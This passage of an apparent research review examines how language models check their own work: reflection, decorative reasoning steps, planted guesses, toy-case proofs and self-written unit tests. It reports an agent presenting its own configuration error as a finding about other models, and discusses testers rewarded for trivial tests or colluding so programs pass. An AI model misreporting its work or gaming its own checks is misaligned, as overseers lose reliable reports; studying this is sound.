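So Qwen3-8B's reflection does some checking, but surviving it is only weak evidence that an answer is right. If all right answers and four-fifths of wrong ones survive, survival has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 and raises the chance that an answer is right from 81% to 84%.

Some of the problems were probably too hard for the model, so the remaining errors don't prove that it was biased toward its first answers. It would help to compare reflection with fresh attempts at the same problems. If the fresh attempts succeeded more often, the first answers would be lowering the model's success rate.

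### What models learn from reflective solutions

Models trained on long solutions full of reflection do better, even though reflection corrects so few answers. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took solutions that stated the right answer more than six times and made six versions of each, ending at the first through the sixth answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version, using the same total amount of text. Models trained on solutions cut at the sixth answer scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on solutions cut at the first. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from reflection. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer solutions show several ways of approaching each problem, which helps a model solve new ones.

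Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. It raised the accuracy of their first answers by 7.7 and 4.6 points, but the contribution of reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Training on corrections didn't help either. Another experiment varied the share of training solutions in which reflection fixed an error, from none to all. After stating a wrong answer, the trained models got the next answer right only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time, and this rate did not rise with the share of corrections in the training data. But the two models solved only about 27% and 44% of the problems, so many of their errors were probably on problems they could not have solved by checking.

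### Guesses made before the reasoning starts

A model may already favor an answer before it writes any reasoning. To measure this, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, made reasoning models answer each question immediately, 64 times, and compared these guesses with each model's answer after normal reasoning. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right for 3.3% of the problems, while its answer after reasoning was right for 76.7%. The reasoning usually led to a different answer on these problems, so it can't have been mainly a justification of the guess.

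The guess did affect how long the model kept checking. When asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 tended to guess two. Its reasoning reached three but then kept questioning that answer and recounting. Across three models and three kinds of task, reasoning was 21% to 43% longer on the half of the questions where guesses were further from the final answer.

Harder questions might produce both worse guesses and longer reasoning, so Dang and colleagues ran two experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model to test whether the guesses caused the longer reasoning. In one, they deleted the question from the model's input as soon as the model stated its first answer, leaving only its own reasoning. The text after the first answer became 31% to 53% shorter. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on letter counting and rose on harder tasks, although the largest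 rise, from 36.7% to 46.7% on AIME 2025, was three more problems out of 30.

In the other experiment, Dang and colleagues planted guesses in the model by training it on 50 differently worded statements of an answer to each of several hundred letter-counting questions. They then asked it those questions. The statements gave a wrong answer where the model's earlier guesses had been close, and the right answer where they had been far off. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on statements about unrelated questions.

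| Planted answer | Change in reasoning length | Accuracy with unrelated training | Accuracy with planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 28% longer | 89.5% | 83.4% |
| Right | 31% shorter | 67.0% | 76.6% |

The planted answers changed some final answers, but the model still got most questions right when the planted answer was wrong. It checked more when its reasoning conflicted with the guess, whereas a model that was simply rationalizing would check less. The danger is greater when a mistake in the reasoning leads to the same wrong answer as the guess, because the model will probably check less when more checking would help.

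### Altering a step and watching the answer

Changing the written reasoning tests more directly whether the answer depends on it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) illustrates this with a problem in which someone has five apples and buys three more. The model's written reasoning correctly gives a total of 8. The researchers change it to say that she buys seven and has 12, then let the model continue. If the model answers 12, it has followed the altered step. If it answers 8 without comment, it has ignored the step. If it points out that the problem says three, not seven, and corrects the total to 8, it has compared the step with the question, as a good check should. Because the answer is 8 in both of the last two cases, an unchanged answer doesn't prove rationalization.

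Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, used alterations like this to score each step of a model's reasoning. They stopped the model after a step, asked for its final result, and recorded the probability it gave to the answer it had originally reached. They then repeated this with small random changes to the numbers in that step, in all the earlier steps, or in both. The score of a step is

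½ × (|P₁ − P₂| + |P₃ − P₄|).

Here P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities with the step intact and altered, respectively, when the earlier steps are intact. P₃ and P₄ are the same probabilities when the earlier steps are altered.

Suppose a model has counted 12, 18 and 20, answered three, and then recounted. If the first count is intact, altering the recount might lower the probability of "three" only from 95% to 94%. If the first count is altered too, altering the recount might lower the probability from 40% to 10%. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. The first comparison alone would make the recount look useless, although the model relied on it when the first count was altered.

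Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if altering it changed the probability by half a percentage point or less on average (a score of 0.005 or less). On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were steps in which the model checked its work. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers and left a correct verification step in place, but the model did not use it and gave a wrong answer. In another, the model used the verification step and recovered the right answer.

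These percentages don't measure how often a model rationalizes, because a step can get a low score when the problem is so easy that the model knows the answer anyway, when other steps contain the same information, or when the model notices the altered number and corrects it. But many low-scoring steps do seem dispensable. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps, the model kept most of its accuracy, whereas its accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps.

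Zhao and colleagues could also influence whether a model used a step. They compared the model's internal activity on high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added the difference to its activity while it processed a chosen step. This could make the model use a sound verification step that it had written but would otherwise have ignored, and correct an earlier error.

### Telling a model to check again

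If a model tends to ignore its own checks, asking for another one may not help. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) added "Wait, let me verify each step..." after a model's reasoning and let it revise its answer, using 40 questions from each benchmark. Qwen 3.5 9B improved from 27.5% to 77.5% on a set of logical deduction problems. But Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87.5% to 65.0% on PrOntoQA, another set of logic problems, or from 35 right answers to 26.

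The paper attributes this fall to the model having already committed strongly to its answers. Another explanation is the net-gain condition, since a model that starts at 87.5% can easily lose accuracy by revising. Some of the gains may also have little to do with checking. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0% to 40% on GPQA-D, a set of science questions. These normally have four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero suggests that many of its first responses contained no usable answer and the extra pass simply gave it another chance to provide one.

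Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, examined whether a model's written diagnosis of a mistake affects its next attempt. Eight models had to write trick questions, each with an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. People are tempted to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models' questions had to differ from those in published tests, and only 59 of the first 256 met all the requirements. When a question failed, the model had to explain why, write itself advice and try again.

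The average share of acceptable questions rose from 23% to 44%. However, when retries failed, they repeated the original kind of fault almost as often with advice (84% to 85% of the time) as without it (89%). Some repetition would happen by chance if one fault is very common, and the models that graded the questions agreed only moderately with human reviewers. Even so, a model can apparently describe what went wrong without using the description.

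### An unnoticed mistake in research work

Newer models can also fail to check their own work in longer tasks. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Rerunning one failed case with a higher limit would probably have exposed the mistake.

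According to Hong and colleagues, a person still has to evaluate such work and fix each mistake. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported tests of six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Concluding an inequality from a few numbers

Some written arguments are too weak to justify an answer even when the answer is correct. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu et al., 2025) tests for such arguments with IneqMath, a benchmark of 200 new olympiad-level problems. Each problem asks for the best constant in an inequality or the correct relation between two expressions. One model checks the final answer, and others check the steps for particular flaws. The *Toy Case Judge* flags solutions that conclude an inequality holds in general because it holds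 for a few specific numbers, such as a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3.

A simple problem of this type asks for the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. Trying a = b = 1 gives 2 ≥ C, and trying a = 1 and b = 4 gives 5 ≥ 2C, so a model might answer that C is 2. This is correct, and the first case proves half of it, because it is a counterexample to every larger C. But neither case proves that the inequality holds for *all* positive a and b when C is 2. It does, because a + b − 2√(ab) equals (√a − √b)², which is never negative.

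A few numbers can also give the wrong constant. One of the benchmark's training problems asks, in effect, for the smallest value of

√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²).

If a model tries only zeros and ones, the smallest value it finds is about 2.41. The true minimum is about 2.12, which occurs when a, b and c are all ½.

The Toy Case Judge agreed with human labels on 91% of 80 solutions. On average, it flagged 59.7% of the solutions by the 24 models in the main results. The table shows seven of those models.

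| Model | Flagged by the Toy Case Judge | Final answer right | Answer right and no flaws flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 76.0% | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| o1 | 65.5% | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.0% | 49.5% | 5.0% |
| o4-mini | 38.0% | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.5% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| o3 | 6.5% | 37.0% | 21.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's low rate is probably misleading. Reasoning models had a limit of 10,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 7% of the problems correctly, so it probably reached the limit on most of them. An unfinished solution contains less for the judge to flag. The limit may also make o3 look more careful than it was. With more tokens, o3's score for right answers with no flagged flaws rose to about 31%. In a separate test on 40 of the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43%, and 48% after criticizing and revising its own solutions,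 a gain of about two problems. All of these models are much weaker at mathematics than the best ones of late 2026, so the rates are out of date.

Grok 3 mini often reached the right answer with an argument that didn't prove it. It got the right answer on 71.5% of the problems and was flagged on 76.0%, so at least 47.5% of its solutions were flagged despite having the right answer. Grading only the final answers would have hidden these flaws.

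### Is this the same mistake that students make?

As written, these solutions look like the work of a student who checks the rule for logarithms on two sets of numbers and declares it proved. Some students do this because they have an empirical proof scheme, so the examples convince them, while others know that examples aren't a proof but can't find anything better.

Models may offer a few numerical cases in place of a proof for reasons that have no close parallel in students. Sheng and colleagues asked for "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps", but each problem required only a constant or a relation as its answer. Much of the training of reasoning models also rewards a correct final answer, whatever argument leads to it. A model trained this way could learn that trying a few numbers is a quick way to get the answer, without learning what counts as a proof. The numbers may also have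 had no influence on the answer. The model might recognize a standard inequality, know the constant, and add a few cases because solutions often include them.

The Toy Case Judge can't distinguish these causes because it is given only the finished text. An experiment could separate them by altering one of the calculated cases so that it contradicts the constant the model is about to give. If the model then changes the constant, it was relying on the examples as evidence. If it corrects the altered calculation, it was checking the examples. If it keeps the constant and doesn't mention the contradiction, it was probably using the examples only to support an answer it already had.

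## Which ways of writing tests catch more errors?

A self-generated test can miss an error because its input doesn't expose the error, or because its expected result is wrong. Most methods for writing better tests address only one of these problems. Some also try to stop the tester from repeating the solver's mistakes.

### Revealing inputs have difficult answers

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) found that the inputs most likely to expose a bug are often those whose correct output is hardest to predict. In one example, a function should return the next palindrome (a number that reads the same backwards) after a given number, but a faulty version works only for multiples of 10. The faulty version passes a test that expects 121 for the input 120. The input 123 exposes the fault, but only if the tester can work out that the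 correct answer is 131.

They measured this on 170 faulty programs that passed between 50% and 95% of the trusted tests, so the remaining errors were fairly subtle. In one prompt, they gave the model only the task and asked for a valid test. In another, they also showed it the program, said the program was wrong, and asked for a test that would make it fail. They then trained models to write such tests with a method called UTGen.

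| Model | Method | Input exposes the fault | Expected result is right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Task only | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Asked to break the program | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | UTGen | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Task only | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Asked to break the program | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | UTGen | 56.1% | 59.2% | 34.7% |

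When the 7B model tried to break the program, its test inputs improved but its expected results were correct less often, so the number of useful tests barely rose. The 32B model avoided this trade-off here, but not on a larger set of 325 faulty programs, where the share of correct expected results fell from 50% to 36%.

UTGen's training data comes from about 48,000 Python problems with reference solutions. The model writes two corrupted versions of each solution and makes five attempts to find an input on which a corrupted version and the reference give different outputs. The reference's output becomes the expected result, so the model doesn't have to predict it. The model then explains why that output is right, and trains on the input, explanation and output. This produced roughly 30,000 examples for each smaller model and 70,000 for the 32B one.

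Prasad and colleagues report that UTGen improved on prompting by 7.59 percentage points, counting only useful tests, which have both an input that exposes the fault and a correct output. On the 170 subtle faults, the gain was 5.1 to 7.1 points, depending on the model. Even after training, the 32B model wrote a useful test only about a third of the time. UTGen did worse than the simplest method, which shows the model only the task, on 158 programs that failed every trusted test. Nearly any input exposed the fault in these programs, so 86% of the 7B model's tests were useful with the simplest method, compared with 72% after UTGen.

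### Deciding whether to keep a repair

Because UTGen's tests are often wrong, Prasad and colleagues pair it with a repair procedure, UTDebug, that doesn't rely on any single test. For each input, the model predicts the output eight times and keeps the most common answer, discarding the test if that answer gets fewer than four votes. UTDebug collects several tests this way, usually three. If the program fails any of them, UTDebug uses one of the failed tests to guide a revision, and it keeps the revision only if the new program passes more of the tests than the old one did.

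Suppose `count_abundant` correctly counts the abundant numbers up to and including n, and the model writes tests for n = 12, 20 and 25 with expected results of 1, 2 and 4. The second result should be 3, so the correct program fails that test and the model might revise the program to exclude n. The revised program passes the test for 20 but fails the one for 12. It passes two of the three tests, as the original did, so UTDebug rejects the change. But if the model misread the task as excluding n when writing every test, it would expect 0, 2 and 4. The correct program would pass one test and the incorrect revision all three, so UTDebug would accept the revision. Voting wouldn't prevent this if most of the eight predictions rested on the same misreading.

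After three rounds, the 32B model had repaired 45.3% of the 170 programs with UTGen's tests and 40.6% with tests from the prompt that asked for tests that would break the program. It repaired 32.9% with only its own written criticism and no tests, and 22.9% with tests written from the task alone. The last figure is probably lowest because UTDebug stops as soon as a program passes all its tests, and faulty programs can pass easy tests.

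Both safeguards helped. On the 325 programs, the 7B model's repair rate fell from 37.5% to 26.2% without the voting and to 34.4% without the rule for rejecting revisions. But the experiments used only faulty programs, so they don't show how often UTDebug would break a correct one.

### Agreement between many programs and many tests

An older method, CodeT (2022), has a model write many programs and many tests for the same task. It then chooses among the programs using what Chen and colleagues describe as "dual agreement", favoring large groups of programs that pass many of the same tests. If six versions of `count_abundant` pass the same eight tests and four other versions pass the same five, CodeT picks one of the six. This works if correct programs agree with one another while wrong ones fail in different ways. If most of the programs and tests leave out n, CodeT will choose the wrong version.

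*PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reran CodeT on six newer models. CodeT raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.4 points on LiveCodeBench. On the easier HumanEval problems, four of the six models gained less than one point, but they had few errors left to remove.

A simpler version chooses the program that passes the most tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this succeeds. Let p be the share of tests that are correct. A right program passes all the correct tests and none of the incorrect ones, so it passes a share p overall. Suppose a wrong program passes a correct test with probability q and an incorrect test with probability w. The difference between the two pass rates is then

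μ = p(1 − q) − (1 − p)w.

If μ is positive, enough independent tests will make right programs score higher than wrong ones. Suppose only 40% of the tests are correct, and wrong programs pass 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the incorrect ones. Right programs pass 40% of all tests and wrong ones pass 22%, so counting passes works even though most of the tests are wrong. But if wrong programs pass half of the incorrect tests because they share the tests' mistakes, they pass 46% overall, and adding more tests makes a wrong program more likely to win.

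Scattered errors seem to be common enough for the method to help. Qwen2.5-14B solved 33.5% of LiveCodeBench problems in one attempt. When it wrote 16 programs and used 16 of its own tests to choose one, it solved 45.1%, even though only 35.7% of its tests were correct.

### Inputs on which two answers disagree

Many tests can't distinguish between two programs because both give the same output. For example, one version of `count_abundant` counts the abundant numbers up to and including n, and the other stops before n, so their outputs differ only when n itself is abundant. A random n from 1 to 100 reveals the difference 22% of the time. Running both programs on 1, 2, 3 and so on reveals it at 12. At least one program must be wrong there, and someone only has to work out the correct answer for 12 to find out which.

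Wang and colleagues describe S*, a 2025 method that uses generated tests to choose between pairs of candidate programs. When they replaced the original Qwen2.5-14B with their own trained version in S* and two related methods, results improved by an average of 8.1%. That comparison measures the benefit of training the model, not of choosing inputs on which programs disagree. *ACE* (2026) also judges test inputs by how programs behave on them rather than by an expected output.

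Comparing two calculations of the same result can also expose faults in mature software. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model-written test of the Clang compiler, which can perform some calculations either while compiling a program or while the program runs. Rounding the same memory address should lead to the same byte either way, but one calculation led to byte 0 and the other to byte 1. This method misses any mistake that both calculations share. For example, two versions of `count_abundant` that both leave out n will agree on every input.

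### Testing a property instead of an exact result

A *property-based test* checks something that should be true of every output, on many generated inputs. The following test for a sorting function uses Hypothesis, a Python library that by default tries 100 inputs:

```
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    ys = my_sort(list(xs))
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
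```

The first assertion checks that no number is larger than the one after it. The second checks that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Suppose `my_sort` wrongly removes duplicates and turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The output is in order, so the first assertion passes, but the second fails because a 3 is missing. Hypothesis then looks for a simpler failing input, such as 0, 0. For a list of whole numbers, only one output can satisfy both assertions, so together they are as strict as an exact expected result.

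Most properties are weaker than that. For example, the result of `count_abundant` should never fall as n increases, and should rise by at most one when n increases by one. The faulty version that leaves out n satisfies both conditions.

In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), Vikram and Sunshine reported that GPT-4 could write correct tests for 21% of the properties they extracted from documentation. More recent work suggests that checking a solution is now often easier for a model than finding one. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 63 of 100 LiveCodeBench problems, but wrote a check that correctly separated right solutions from wrong ones for 87. On the hardest third, it solved 32% and wrote a valid check for 76%.

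Property-Generated Solver (PGS) has a model propose five properties for each task and discards any that contradict the examples in the task description. It then tests the model's program on 64 inputs. If the program violates a property, the model receives the shortest failing input and the violated property, and revises the program up to five times. This raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 64.4% to 76.5%, compared with 70.8% for CodeT. Using properties accounted for 1.3 points of the 12.1-point gain, choosing the shortest failing input for 2.8, discarding bad properties for 3.1 and repeating the process for 4.9.

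Before any repairs, 25.3% of the programs ran normally but gave a wrong answer. The property checks caught half of these, leaving 12.6%. The share of programs counted as correct stayed at 64.4%, so the checks raised few or no false alarms. Excluding crashes and timeouts, about 72% of programs were correct before the checks, compared with 84% of those that passed the checks. PGS uses trusted examples to discard bad properties, and without such examples a model would probably raise more false alarms.

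Naziri and colleagues found many more false alarms when they tested ten large programs, including PostgreSQL, PyTorch and Clang. They used Agentic-PBT, a tool in which a coding agent reads a program's documentation and code, writes property tests, and revises those whose failures it considers false alarms. With Claude Opus 5, only 9 of 30 sampled failures revealed real bugs. For a simpler tool that never runs its tests, 4 of 30 did. The samples are too small to show that the tools differ, but they show that failed property tests are often false alarms.

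Further checking made the failures much more useful. Another model filtered them, and the researchers read and reproduced those that remained before reporting 180 bugs. The programs' maintainers confirmed 65 new bugs and rejected only three reports. Another 44 were real bugs that other people had already reported. Wrong results, rather than crashes or hangs, accounted for 156 of the reports, so a tool that looks only for crashes would have missed them.

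Revising a test after a false alarm can also remove an input that exposes a real failure. While testing a PyTorch function that rearranges lists of numbers, the agent reported a failure when there were no dimensions to rearrange. Its final test no longer included such inputs, so running that test alone would not reveal the failure.

### Should the tester see the answer?

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis found that models caught more faults when they couldn't see the faulty program. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, the 32B model wrote far more useful tests when it saw the program, but the prompt also told it that the program was wrong, which gave it a reason to distrust the code.

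Another experiment suggests that seeing the code mainly helps with choosing inputs. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the solver, to write programs and another, the tester, to write tests for them. The solver's accuracy on an extended version of HumanEval was 72.7% when the tester could see the programs and 68.7% when it couldn't. They used a reference solution to correct any wrong expected results during training, so the tester could study the code without misleading the solver.

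A tester could therefore use the code to choose an input, then predict the output from the task alone. When Hamidi and colleagues tried something close to this, detection improved only slightly.

Writing the tests before the program guarantees that the tester hasn't seen the answer. But if the tests stay in the conversation, the model may copy their mistakes into the program. The experiments described here varied what the tester could see, not whether it wrote the tests first, so they support this practice only indirectly.

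### Does a different model make a better tester?

A different model might not share the solver's misunderstanding. On LiveCodeBench, He and colleagues compared testers for the DeepSeek model. DeepSeek reached 76.5% when it tested its own programs, 76.1% with Qwen3-30B as the tester and 74.9% with Qwen2.5-Coder. The other two models were weaker programmers, solving 52% and 32% of the problems themselves, so any benefit from their independence may have made up for their lower ability. The comparison shows that a much weaker model can be almost as useful a tester as the solver itself.

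Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini averaged 5.5 points higher accuracy across five benchmarks when a small model trained to write tests replaced it as tester. GPT-4.1-mini gained 1.8 points. The small model was also a better tester than its own untrained version, so some of the gain probably came from skill at writing tests rather than independence from the solver. Separating the two effects would require equally skilled testers, some of which share the solver's errors and some of which don't.

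Different models share many errors, at least on multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so this doesn't prove that the models reason alike, but their agreement on a wrong answer is misleading either way.

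Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they pick wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. That figure falls to 91% if they are both wrong on 12% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

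Independently written programs can also fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) recalls a classic experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which this often happened with human-written programs, partly because the programmers had read ambiguous specifications the same way. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 agent-written programs on a million inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, but groups of the others failed on the same inputs, even though different agents had written them in different programming languages. A second model is therefore least likely to help when the task is easy to misread in a particular way.

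### Training the solver and tester together

Training the tester and solver together lets the tester learn from the solver's actual mistakes, but it can also reward easy tests. If a test gets a reward whenever every right program passes it, the tester can be rewarded for tests that wrong programs also pass. CURE, a joint training method from Wang and colleagues, uses a stricter reward. If all the right programs pass a test, it gains one point for each wrong program that fails it. If at least one right program fails the test, it loses one point for each wrong program that passes it.

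Suppose a model writes ten right programs and six wrong ones. CURE's reward gives no points to a test that all 16 pass, and four points to a test that the ten right programs pass and four of the wrong ones fail. The simpler reward would treat these two tests as equally good. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-14B, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of incorrect ones after training with the simpler reward, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% after training with CURE's.

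A large gain in test accuracy brought only a modest gain in choosing programs. Across five benchmarks, CURE training raised the average share of correct tests written by Qwen2.5-14B from 40% to 83%. Choosing among 16 programs with 16 tests improved accuracy over a single attempt by 9.4 points before training and 11.7 points afterwards. Wrong programs may also pass many of the additional correct tests. The trained model also wrote better programs, so the remaining errors may have been harder to catch.

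CURE trains one model to write both programs and tests. *Code-A1* argues that a single model that sees its own code may write trivial tests so that its programs pass. It therefore trains a solver, which is rewarded more when its programs pass, and a separate tester, which is rewarded more when they fail. In one example, a program had to find sets of three numbers that add up to zero, without listing the same set twice. It passed the human-written tests, but the tester learned to try the input −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which revealed that the program repeated sets.

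Using two models helped only slightly. On average across three benchmarks, programs by the separately trained solver were 0.3 to 1.5 points more accurate than those by a single model that wrote both programs and tests. To prevent collusion, the single model couldn't see its programs when writing tests, so the comparison doesn't show how often it would collude if it could see them. A separate tester can also learn to write trivial tests, as it did when *Code-A1* rewarded it only for valid tests and not for making programs fail.

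Both methods still need a trusted way to check correctness during training. *Code-A1* checks expected results against reference solutions, and CURE uses trusted tests to decide which programs are right. A tester trained with CURE could then replace the trusted tests when training another model, and that model improved about as much as it did with the trusted tests.
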